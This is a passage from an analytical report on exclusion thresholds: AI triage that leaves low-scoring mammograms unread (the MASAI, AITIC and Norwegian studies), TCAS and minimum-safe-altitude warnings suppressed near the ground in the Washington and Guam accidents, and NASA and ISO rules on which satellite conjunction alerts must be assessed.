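In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues applied an early version of Transpara to 2,652 past examinations, 653 of them with cancer, and calculated what would happen if no radiologist read the examinations that scored low. A year later, Dembrower and colleagues ran a similar simulation on the scans of 7,364 women, using software from another company, Lunit. Ridley reports their results in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*.

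| Simulation | Scans excluded | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, scores 1–2 | 17% | 1% |
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, scores 1–5 | 47% | 7% |
| Dembrower and colleagues, lowest 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Dembrower and colleagues, lowest 70% | 70% | 0.3% |
| Dembrower and colleagues, lowest 80% | 80% | 2.6% |

The two teams counted different cancers, so the second simulation may not be as much safer as it looks. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues included cancers that doctors had found by touch, ultrasound or other means, some of which a mammogram may not show. Six radiologists had read the mammogram of one of the lowest-scoring cancers, and none had recalled the patient. Dembrower and colleagues counted only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. There were apparently 347 of these, so the percentages correspond to zero, one and nine lost cancers. Even zero out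 of 347 is compatible with a true loss rate of almost 1%.

Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues also measured the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well readers' ratings separate cancers from healthy scans. It changed by less than 1% when software excluded scans scored 1–5, even though that rule excluded 7% of the cancers. Excluding scans also removes false alarms, which raises the area under the curve, and radiologists had already missed some of the excluded cancers. The measure is therefore not sensitive enough to show whether an exclusion threshold is safe.

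Dembrower and colleagues suggested using some of the saved time for extra assessment of women with high scores whose scans the radiologists had cleared. Women with the top 5% of these scores had 27% of the later interval cancers and 35% of the cancers found at the next round. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reported in December on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that tested this idea. Women who had an MRI after a negative mammogram with a high AI risk score had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This result supports extra assessment for high-scoring women, but it doesn't show whether low-scoring scans are safe to leave unread.

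### From two readers to one in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a milder change. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to a process in which Transpara software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Readers could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and detection results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the two-year follow-up.

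| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |

The miss rate here is the number of interval cancers divided by the number of all cancers, whether screening found them or they appeared later. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the same share of healthy women were wrongly recalled in both groups.

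The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the observed 12% reduction clinically relevant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its safety target.

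AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Later screening rounds would have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, although about half of those were high-grade. By the usual definition, the miss rate fell, but the drop probably overstates how much harm the new process prevented.

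MASAI left no scan unread on purpose, but an earlier safety analysis shows what a single reader found at each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported these figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
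| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If radiologists had not read the scans scored 1–7, they would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining 46,345 readings and missed up to six of the 244 cancers, or 2.5%. At 50 scans an hour, they spent about 100 hours reading this group for each cancer they found.

Six may be an undercount, because the radiologist knew that the software considered these scans low-risk. The earlier chest X-ray experiment found that a "normal" label makes people miss more. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence readers, hoping for fewer false alarms among low-scoring scans and fewer misses among high-scoring ones.

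Radiologists also used information not in the image. About a quarter of the recalls among scans scored 1–9 were for symptoms women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that drops human reading would need another way to act on those reports.

### No reader at all in Spain

The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested the more radical change. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it in detail. It included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. About 45% of them had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image.

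The trial applied two strategies to every scan. In one, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the other, software automatically classified scans with scores of 1–7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

| | Double reading | No reader for scores 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

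The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers than standard reading. It found 54 cancers that standard reading had missed, but failed to find 24 others that standard reading detected. Of those 24, 11 were among the 19,917 scans that the software had cleared without a radiologist. The other 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with AI support.

The drawback was about 220 more recalls, an increase of 14.8%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate met the trial's non-inferiority test, whereas OncoDaily reports that it failed. OncoDaily must be right if the margin was a relative increase of 5%, as it states. Local rules may have contributed to the increase. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that either reader in Córdoba can recall a woman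 without a consensus meeting, so no second discussion filters out extra suspicions.

AITIC is strong evidence about the cancers that two radiologists can see, but it has no results on interval cancers, and its figures leave out any cancer that both strategies missed. Two radiologists also read every low-scoring scan without AI, so no woman's care depended on the exclusion, and the trial could not show what happens when care does depend on it.

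The comparison between the two strategies also tests exclusion and AI support together, although it was the support that found the extra cancers. A programme could keep the support and still have one radiologist read each low-scoring scan. In AITIC, this would have taken 19,917 more readings to find at most 11 more cancers, or about 1,800 readings per cancer, compared with about 420 for standard double reading in MASAI. Anyone who defends exclusion because it found more cancers overall still has to explain why those 11 were not worth the extra work, though a shortage of radiologists may be a good enough reason.

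### What each step saves and costs

The Norwegian data allow a direct comparison of the two steps. Larsen and colleagues took the radiologists' original decisions and worked out which cancers each rule would have kept. The miss rates below add the 205 interval cancers:

| Rule | Readings saved | Cancers lost, of 752 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every scan | 0% | 0 | 21.4% |
| One reader for scores 1–7, two for the rest | 35% | 6 | 22.0% |
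| No reader for scores 1–5, two for the rest | 50% | 17 | 23.2% |
| No reader for 1–5, one up to 7.5, two for the rest | 63% | 21 | 23.6% |
| No reader for scores 1–7, two for the rest | 70% | 33 | 24.9% |
| No reader for scores 1–9, two for score 10 | 90% | 99 | 31.8% |

For scores 1–7, going from two readers to one removes about 86,000 readings and misses six cancers, because the first radiologist had already found 27 of the 33 cancers in this group. Going from one reader to none removes the same number of readings but misses those 27 as well. The first step therefore removes about 14,000 readings for each cancer missed, and the second only about 3,200.

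A mixed rule does better than a single cutoff at 7. If no one reads the scans in the lowest half of scores and one reader checks the next quarter, a programme saves 63% of readings and misses 21 cancers. Leaving all scans with scores up to 7 unread saves 70% of readings but misses 33 cancers.

The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. MASAI and AITIC suggest that they do better with AI support, which could make up for the cancers in the unread scans. Radiologists had discussed 43 of the Norwegian interval cancers at consensus meetings and dismissed them, although all 43 had scores of at least 8. Recognising 33 of those would have made up for every cancer lost by leaving scans with scores of 1–7 unread.

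In routine use in Copenhagen, the first step has reduced workload by almost exactly the predicted amount. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* reports that one radiologist now reads each of the roughly 70% of scans with the lowest risk, and that the workload has fallen by 33.4%. One Norwegian trial is similarly cautious, with one reader for low- and medium-risk scans and two for high-risk scans, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*.

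Software can also replace the second radiologist for every scan. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a simulation on more than 249,000 Danish mammograms in which this cut the workload by 48.7% and sensitivity by 1.5%. But Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, warn that this approach may only move the work to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements. They also found that triage consistently halves the workload without compromising detection.

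Arbitration can also undo some of the benefit. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a British study of 50,000 women in which 8,732 cases needed arbitration. The arbitrators overruled many of the software's false alarms, but they also overruled the software on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

Where only one radiologist reads each scan, as is usual in the United States, no radiologist reads the excluded scans. In a simulation reported by Radiology Business, when radiologists skipped 19.3% of scans, their miss rate rose from 9.4% to 9.9%.

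### Waiting for the truth

Critics say that two years of follow-up is too short. A slow-growing tumour in an unread scan may take another screening round or two to show up, and a programme that stops counting at two years will record that scan as correctly excluded. Interval cancers that appear within two years are still a good early check, because they include many of the fast-growing tumours that do the most harm if missed.

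The count can also make exclusion look worse than it is, because some interval cancers were not visible on the earlier scan. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-read the scans of 46 women who later developed interval cancers. They judged 17% to be clear misses and 41% to show no sign of cancer, with the rest in between. A Swiss review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, classed 31.1% of interval cancers as potentially missed. The share depends on the method, partly because a tumour is easier to see once the reader knows it is there. To judge an exclusion rule fairly, a programme would have to mix the earlier scans with healthy ones and have radiologists read them without knowing the outcome.

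A trial that leaves scans unread may also need to be larger than MASAI. The 11 cancers in AITIC's unread scans amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If they had all become interval cancers and nothing else had changed, the interval-cancer rate would have been 20% higher than in MASAI's control group, exactly the limit set for MASAI. Even with about 106,000 women, MASAI's confidence interval was wide enough to come close to that limit.

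Screening software may be out of date by the time a trial reports its results. MASAI began in 2021 with version 1.7 of Transpara and published its interval-cancer result nearly five years later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before. A threshold tested on one version may therefore not exclude the same scans on the next. The MASAI team plans to store its mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on scans with known outcomes. Researchers could then measure a new version's errors without waiting another five years, but they could not learn how radiologists would respond to its scores.

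### One vendor and changing populations

MASAI, AITIC and the Norwegian simulation all used the same version of the same product, but there is some evidence from other products. Dembrower and colleagues used Lunit's software, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system had higher sensitivity than the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, reviewed in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04. These results make it likely that other good systems could support exclusion, but they do not provide thresholds for those systems, because a score of 7 on one product does not mean the same thing on another.

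The same product behaves differently in different places. It is designed to score 70% of scans 1–7, but the share was 64% in AITIC and 76% in MASAI. Nine of the 11 cancers that AITIC left unread were in tomosynthesis scans, which made up less than half of all scans, so the threshold may need to be lower for that type of image. When researchers connected Google's system to 12 British sites, its scores shifted enough that they had to set new thresholds. MASAI collected no data on ethnicity, but the British study found no systematic differences between demographic groups.

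The usual reply is to recalibrate at each site and keep monitoring. A programme can easily check within days whether the share of scans at each score has changed, long before any interval cancers appear, but it cannot tell from that alone whether the share of cancers at each score has changed too. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, want automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the software before any programme leaves a large share of scans unread. The image-quality checks are easy to overlook because a radiologist can notice a blurred scan while reading it.

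Scans that the software fails to score need a safe default. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an IT error kept 29.1% of women's images from reaching the software, and 10.4% of the examinations sent to it fell outside its criteria. In MASAI, unscored scans went to standard double reading, so a failure to score added work without excluding more scans. Satcat's 48-hour rule for conjunctions does the opposite by dropping an event with no recent message to No level.

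### Where the comparison with satellites fails

Screening researchers can measure a filter's miss rate against actual cancers because there are enough of them to count. MASAI's control group had about 355 in two years. NASA's dataset of 76,225 conjunctions contains no collisions, so satellite researchers have to use the last calculated collision probability in place of the outcome.

A cancer missed at screening may still be found later, when the woman notices a symptom or a radiologist sees the tumour at the next round, although the delay can make treatment harder and interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis. A collision cannot be caught at a later screening, and its debris endangers other operators. This is one reason the two fields accept such different risks. In MASAI and AITIC, readers found 0.2 to 0.6 cancers per 1,000 scans scored 1–7, or a probability of 2e-4 to 6e-4 per unread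 scan. That is higher than the Pc at which most operators would move a satellite, and thousands of times the upper edge of NASA's lowest band. A threshold or acceptable rate of loss from one field is therefore unsuitable for the other.

Collision screening has an advantage over breast screening because software can reopen an event it closed too early when new messages arrive, whereas a mammogram is scored once and the next image comes years later.

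Satellite operators could still copy AITIC's paired design by running a new filter alongside their existing rule, so that no satellite depends on the filter during the test. They would learn how often the two disagree and how much work the filter would save. Biopsies in Córdoba could show which strategy was right about a suspicious scan. The closest equivalent for a conjunction would be precise tracking of both objects after the encounter.

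## Aircraft collision and terrain warnings that are switched off by design

Filters for satellites and mammograms score each case and exclude those with low scores, but aviation systems also exclude warnings by location. An airliner's collision-avoidance system stops giving escape commands when the aircraft is close to the ground, no matter how near another aircraft is. Controllers' computers can also exclude low-flying aircraft across a whole region from their warnings. Nobody reviews these warnings, because the equipment never raises them. Aircraft were inside such excluded zones in two fatal accidents, on Guam in 1997 and near Washington in 2025.

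### Two levels of warning

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses their automatic replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and height. In 1989, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring TCAS, three years after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Certain commercial aircraft have had to carry the current type, TCAS II, since 1993, according to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

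The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the two levels of warning in TCAS II in its final report on the Washington collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A traffic advisory announces "Traffic, traffic" and highlights the other aircraft on a display. Pilots should look for that aircraft, but airlines train them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. A resolution advisory commands pilots to climb, descend or level off, and they should obey it at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate their commands.

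### What TCAS suppresses near the ground

TCAS withdraws its warnings in stages as an aircraft gets lower:

| Warning | Suppressed below this height above ground |
|---|---|
| Command to descend faster | About 1,450 feet |
| Command to descend | About 1,100 feet |
| All resolution advisories | 900 feet when descending, 1,100 feet when climbing |
| Spoken traffic advisory | 400 feet when descending, 600 feet when climbing |

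Below the last of these heights, the word "TRAFFIC" still appears on the pilots' main display. *Low level events* (2016), a bulletin on TCAS, gives 1,550 feet for the first row. It also explains that the heights differ between climbing and descending so that warnings don't switch on and off as an aircraft crosses hilly ground.

Resolution advisories are suppressed at low heights for two reasons. A command to descend could fly a low aircraft into the ground, and advisories near the ground could be nuisance alerts, aviation's name for false alarms. When engineers set the heights below which advisories are suppressed, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger them in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can help reduce these alerts, but the NTSB found that nobody had ever adjusted the heights.

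Terrain is a good reason to suppress commands to descend, but TCAS also suppresses commands to climb, mainly to avoid nuisance alerts. Wagner describes the heights below which TCAS suppresses commands as a tradeoff to minimise these alerts. The original nuisance problem has partly gone away, although TCAS also issues many unneeded commands when pilots are safely keeping clear of each other by sight, as they often do near airports.

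The excluded zone covers the end of every flight, when the aircraft is approaching the place where traffic converges. On a standard three-degree approach, an aircraft is about 17,200 feet (900 ÷ tan 3°), or 2.8 nautical miles, from touchdown when it descends through 900 feet. At 130 knots, the crew cannot receive a resolution advisory for nearly 80 seconds before touchdown.

### The collision near Washington

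On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. To make room between arrivals, the controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. The path to runway 33 crossed a charted helicopter route along the Potomac River, where an Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south.

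The route had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and closer if it flew further out over the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people aboard died.

NTSB reconstructed what each person saw and heard:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
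| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. They report it in sight, and the controller lets them keep clear of it visually. |
| 26 | A conflict alert sounds and flashes in the control tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in the jet, at a height of 448 feet. |
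| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocks the instruction. |
| 15 | The helicopter crew again report an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation. |
| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter. |

The jet was well below 900 feet, so TCAS gave no resolution advisory as the two aircraft converged. It was within 50 feet of the height below which the spoken traffic advisory would have stopped. That advisory did not include the helicopter's position, so the pilots would have had to find the helicopter on a display before looking outside. Both pilots were busy with the final turn and landing checks, and the helicopter was a light that appeared not to move against the city lights. They could also hear the controller's side of the conversation with the helicopter, which may have reassured them.

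The lack of a command could have been misleading. Investigators asked five PSA pilots at what heights TCAS suppresses its warnings, and only one gave the correct height for resolution advisories. A pilot who does not know that height could take silence to mean that the other aircraft is not a serious threat. A low Pc is similarly ambiguous when it results from poor tracking, because the actual risk may not be low.

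The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots carried tablets with an app that could have warned them about the jet 48 seconds before the collision. The app also has a height limit, giving no spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only 9 feet above that. The limit made no difference on this flight because the crew's helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and Army pilots rarely looked at the tablets while flying low along the river.

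### What a resolution advisory might have changed

NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the helicopter route so close to the runway's approach path and for failing to review the route or act on the known risk. It also named the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, an overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. It did not name the suppressed warning as the probable cause, but it listed the limitations of the warning systems on both aircraft among the contributing factors. NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but could not prevent the collision because of its activation criteria and height limits, and that a resolution advisory "may have prevented the collision."

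MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested this by simulating the encounter at least 100 times for each combination of equipment, with different tracking errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but obeyed a resolution advisory five seconds after it began. The simulation did not represent aircraft size, so the researchers counted near misses, in which the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Some runs used TCAS's successor, ACAS X, which has versions for airliners (Xa) and helicopters (Xr).

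| Change to the equipment | Reduction in near misses |
|---|---|
| TCAS in the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Draft version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter, TCAS heights unchanged in the jet | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. It still would not have issued a resolution advisory, which commands a maneuver, because it has the same height limits as TCAS.

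These results are a good reason to reconsider the heights, but not enough to choose new ones. The researchers simulated a single encounter that had ended in a collision. They did not count how many unnecessary commands a 300-foot limit would produce on safe approaches, or how many landings crews would abandon as a result.

### Warnings that left no record

There was plenty of evidence before the accident that helicopters and airliners were passing close to each other near the airport. NTSB gathered these counts, some of which overlap:

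| Type of record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisories in airliners caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 5,328 |
| Resolution advisories in airliners caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 |
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart and less than 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart and less than 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |

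Safety staff paid most attention to resolution advisories, which TCAS could not give below 900 feet on approach. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories, and about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record traffic advisories for later analysis. A national programme that pools airlines' safety data had found clusters of resolution advisories near bridges some distance from the airport, but there were none to find closer to the runway.

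Judged by resolution advisories alone, the airport looked better than average, with 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. It ranked 114th of 257 airports. These figures could not reflect a danger at 300 feet because the height limit suppressed advisories there. The limit had therefore removed both the warnings and much of the evidence needed to judge whether removing them was safe.

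This explains only part of the failure, because the FAA also had radar records that did not depend on TCAS. Its automated system for finding risky encounters produced 874 reports around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of them as near midair collisions. Pilots were also filing about 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airliners. Tower staff had identified a hotspot where the collision later happened and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. FAA officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that the organisation had missed these signs.

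### NTSB's recommendations and the move to ACAS X

In March 2025 the FAA removed the section of the route near the airport from its helicopter charts, and in January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had decided to remove the whole route and one other. This keeps helicopters out of one dangerous place but leaves the TCAS height limits unchanged everywhere else.

On 17 February 2026, NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations and asked for a response within 90 days. Several concern suppressed or uninformative warnings:

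- The FAA should study whether ACAS Xa can safely give both kinds of advisory at lower heights. If it can, aircraft that must carry TCAS should get the new limits.
- New airliners should carry ACAS X, and existing ones should change over to it. Helicopters in the busiest airport airspace should carry ACAS Xr once its standard is ready.
- Spoken traffic advisories should include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height.
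- Alerts in control towers should reflect how serious a conflict is.
- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.

Radar would help fill the gap in the TCAS records because it can count close encounters at heights where TCAS gives no command.

ACAS X could make lower limits practical. It combines transponder replies with the position and velocity that aircraft broadcast, and uses a probabilistic model to estimate the threat. FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% and produces 65% fewer alerts than TCAS. Those are general results, however, and the FAA still needs to know how many unnecessary alerts the system would give below 900 feet.

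Adoption of ACAS Xa has been slow. Its standard has existed since 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify in Europe. According to the NTSB, as of January 2026 no ACAS Xa system was in operational use and no rule required airlines to change over. The FAA had stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers could keep producing existing ones indefinitely. The standard for ACAS Xr was still a draft.

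### The low-altitude warning on Guam

In the second accident, the excluded zone was an area on a controller's radar. The minimum safe altitude warning system alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, so they can warn the crew. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit Nimitz Hill while approaching Guam's airport. The part of the landing system that guides pilots down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to descend without it. FAA's *Boeing 747-300* reports that 228 of the 254 people on board died.

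Investigators who visited the radar facility found that the warning was off in almost all of Guam's airspace. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) attributes this to settings that staff had prepared in March 1993, more than four years before the crash. To get rid of numerous nuisance alerts, staff had deliberately limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out.

The ring where the system could still give a warning makes up (55² − 54²) ÷ 55², or 3.6%, of the area within 55 nautical miles. Even that figure overstates the protection that remained. Guam is only about 30 miles long, so the ring must have been over open sea, far from the hills and from any aircraft about to land.

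The NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to adequately brief and fly the approach, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to effectively monitor it. The NTSB found that the FAA contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning and failing "to adequately manage the system." The FAA account attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns". This may refer to false warnings, since controllers would reasonably consider a warning unreliable if it was usually false.

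The criticism of the FAA's management applies beyond this setting. Controllers hear every nuisance alert, so the benefit of switching a warning off is obvious immediately. The drawback is a small chance that a real warning will be missing when someone needs it, and nobody can tell this from a quiet system. Unless somebody has to check the exclusion regularly, it can easily stay in place until an accident.

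A smaller exclusion zone might have removed most of the nuisance alerts while keeping the warning elsewhere, but it might not have saved flight 801. If many of the false alarms came from aircraft passing safely over high ground near the airport, even a carefully drawn zone could have included Nimitz Hill. To keep the warning there with fewer false alarms, staff would have had to adjust the height that triggered it, which is harder than switching it off.

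### The case for suppressing warnings

People stop responding to a warning system that is usually wrong. Controllers in the Washington tower, for example, told investigators that they often heard the conflict alert, including for aircraft that were already moving apart. In the half hour before the collision, it was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, although some of these were the same alert continuing. Any of three calculations can trigger the alert, but it looks and sounds the same whichever one does, so controllers have to judge for themselves how serious each alert is.

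The NTSB cites a 2007 study of 607 such alerts by Allendoerfer and colleagues. Controllers at terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports, did not respond to 44% of them, and none of those cases led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert began. The NTSB gives an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts and warns that such rates may desensitise controllers.

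The study is better evidence that most alerts are unhelpful than that controllers miss real dangers. The controllers who ignored alerts were apparently right to do so. The Washington controller did respond to the alert. He finished with another helicopter, then spoke to the one in conflict about six seconds after the alert began. But he asked a question when the situation called for an urgent warning to both crews. An alert that showed the severity of the conflict might have prompted that warning.

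Nuisance alerts would be more disruptive in the cockpit, because pilots have to obey a resolution advisory. A false advisory shortly before landing could make the crew abandon the approach and climb, which would add to the controller's work and might bring the aircraft closer to other traffic. If crews learned that advisories near runways were usually wrong, they might hesitate over a correct one at a higher altitude.

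The Washington records give a rough upper limit on the number of these commands. Helicopters caused about 111 recorded traffic advisories a month in airliners. If aircraft that did not record advisories received them equally often, the total was about 220 a month, or seven a day among roughly 800 commercial flights. Only some of these happened below 900 feet, and many would not have become serious enough for a resolution advisory. Even one or two unnecessary climbs a day, however, would burden controllers who were already struggling to space arrivals.

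There is therefore a good case for suppressing some warnings near the ground, and TCAS does this more carefully than the Guam settings did, removing the most dangerous commands first and keeping a visual warning to the end. But it keeps no count of the commands it withholds. Aircraft could continue to calculate resolution advisories below 900 feet and record them without showing them to the crew. Analysts could then compare those records with radar tracks to learn how many of the commands were unnecessary and how many would have moved an aircraft out of danger.

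## Space-safety rules on which alerts must be assessed

Satellite operators mostly choose which collision alerts to leave unread, whereas TCAS stops giving commands at the same heights in every airliner that carries it. NASA has rules that bind its own missions, other operators can follow a voluntary international standard, and the European Union is still debating a law. NASA's rules and the standard explain in some detail how to handle a conjunction above a threshold, but neither requires anyone to check the conjunctions below it.

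### Binding duties and guidance

NASA's procedural requirement NPR 8079.1 (2023) sets minimum rules for the spacecraft NASA owns, develops or operates. The rules are mandatory for NASA employees until June 2028, but they do not bind the public unless a law or contract makes them apply. In the document, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "is" or "are" a description. Most of its passages on sorting conjunctions contain no "shall", so they are not requirements.

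The best-practice handbook, which NASA revised in August 2026, explains these rules and presents them to other operators as an example of responsible practice. It is only guidance, but it can affect a licence application. When US regulators ask NASA to review a launch licence request, a NASA office compares the request with the handbook and reports back. The regulator still makes the decision, so an operator that departs from the handbook may still get a licence.

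The newest international text is ISO's *Space systems* (ISO 23705), published in June 2026. Its many "shall" clauses are for operators and the organisations that send them warnings, but they apply only to those who adopt the standard or whose contract or regulator requires it.

| | NPR 8079.1 | NASA's handbook | ISO 23705 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for action | 1e-4 as a baseline, which a mission's agreement can change | 1e-4 recommended | Left to a "decision authority" or "approving agent" |
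| Must a person look? | Describes analysts' work without a "shall" | Recommends evaluating each conjunction, but not who should do it | Describes staff review only in a note |
| Automated closure | Allowed in effect | No limits in its advice on risk assessment | No limits in its threshold rules |
| Automated manoeuvres | Allowed, with a way to halt them | Allowed, with a way to pause or abort them | Recognised in two of six categories |
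| Records | A plan and an operating agreement for each mission | Manoeuvre plans shared with others | Written methods and roles |

### Who chooses the threshold

NASA's baseline is to act if, at the commitment point, the probability of collision (Pc) is above 1e-4 or the predicted miss distance is smaller than the hard-body radius. The project manager "considers" this threshold, and the mission's agreement with CARA can document a different one. Managers of uncrewed missions "shall establish with CARA an agreement" on screening, risk assessment and mitigation, so a mission needs an agreed process before it flies.

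The lower boundary of 1e-7, which 91% of events in NASA's data fell below, comes from a separate guide. It does not appear in the five chapters of NASA's binding document or in the handbook's recommendations on risk assessment. The binding text gives a value only for the upper boundary, which 0.4% of events exceeded.

This is easier to justify because the events with a collision probability (Pc) below 1e-7 carried almost none of the calculated risk. Checking closed events would test whether their low Pc values can be trusted.

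The handbook lets missions choose a stricter threshold, such as 1e-5, and NASA says this caution may allow simpler risk assessment elsewhere. An operator can in effect save analysts' time by making more manoeuvres. Starlink has taken this approach much further, with a threshold of 3e-7.

ISO's requirements give no Pc value. Operators "shall mitigate collision risk which exceeds" the thresholds that their decision authority specifies, and warning providers must alert operators to conjunctions above thresholds chosen in the same way. Other clauses refer to an "approving agent", and ISO defines neither term. The meaning is clear enough where a regulator has set a threshold. Elsewhere, a company could presumably name its own management as the authority, choose a threshold of 1 in 100 and still comply.

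There is a reasonable case for not setting a fixed threshold, because ESA's calculations show that the best threshold depends on a satellite's altitude, its tracking data and how late it can manoeuvre. ISO recommends that warning providers take their minimum thresholds from the examples in its annexes, which are provided for information only. It also recommends that a manoeuvre reduce Pc to at most a tenth of the threshold, a looser target than NASA's of about a thirtieth.

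Under ISO's definition, an approach counts as a conjunction only if its distance, its probability or some combination of measures passes a specified threshold. A duty to assess conjunctions therefore does not cover approaches that fail this test.

### Whether a person has to look

According to NASA, CARA handles incoming data with "a combination of automated and manual methods". The document describes the analysts' assessment, CARA's recommendation and the project manager's decision in the present tense and does not use "shall". Its only sentence on the remaining events is "Low-risk conjunctions require no further action."

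A manager who decides not to act on a high-risk event notifies CARA. If circumstances prevent adequate action, CARA reports the remaining risk to the Office of the Chief Engineer. Someone is therefore accountable for each serious event that a mission does not act on, but no one is accountable for events that software closed.

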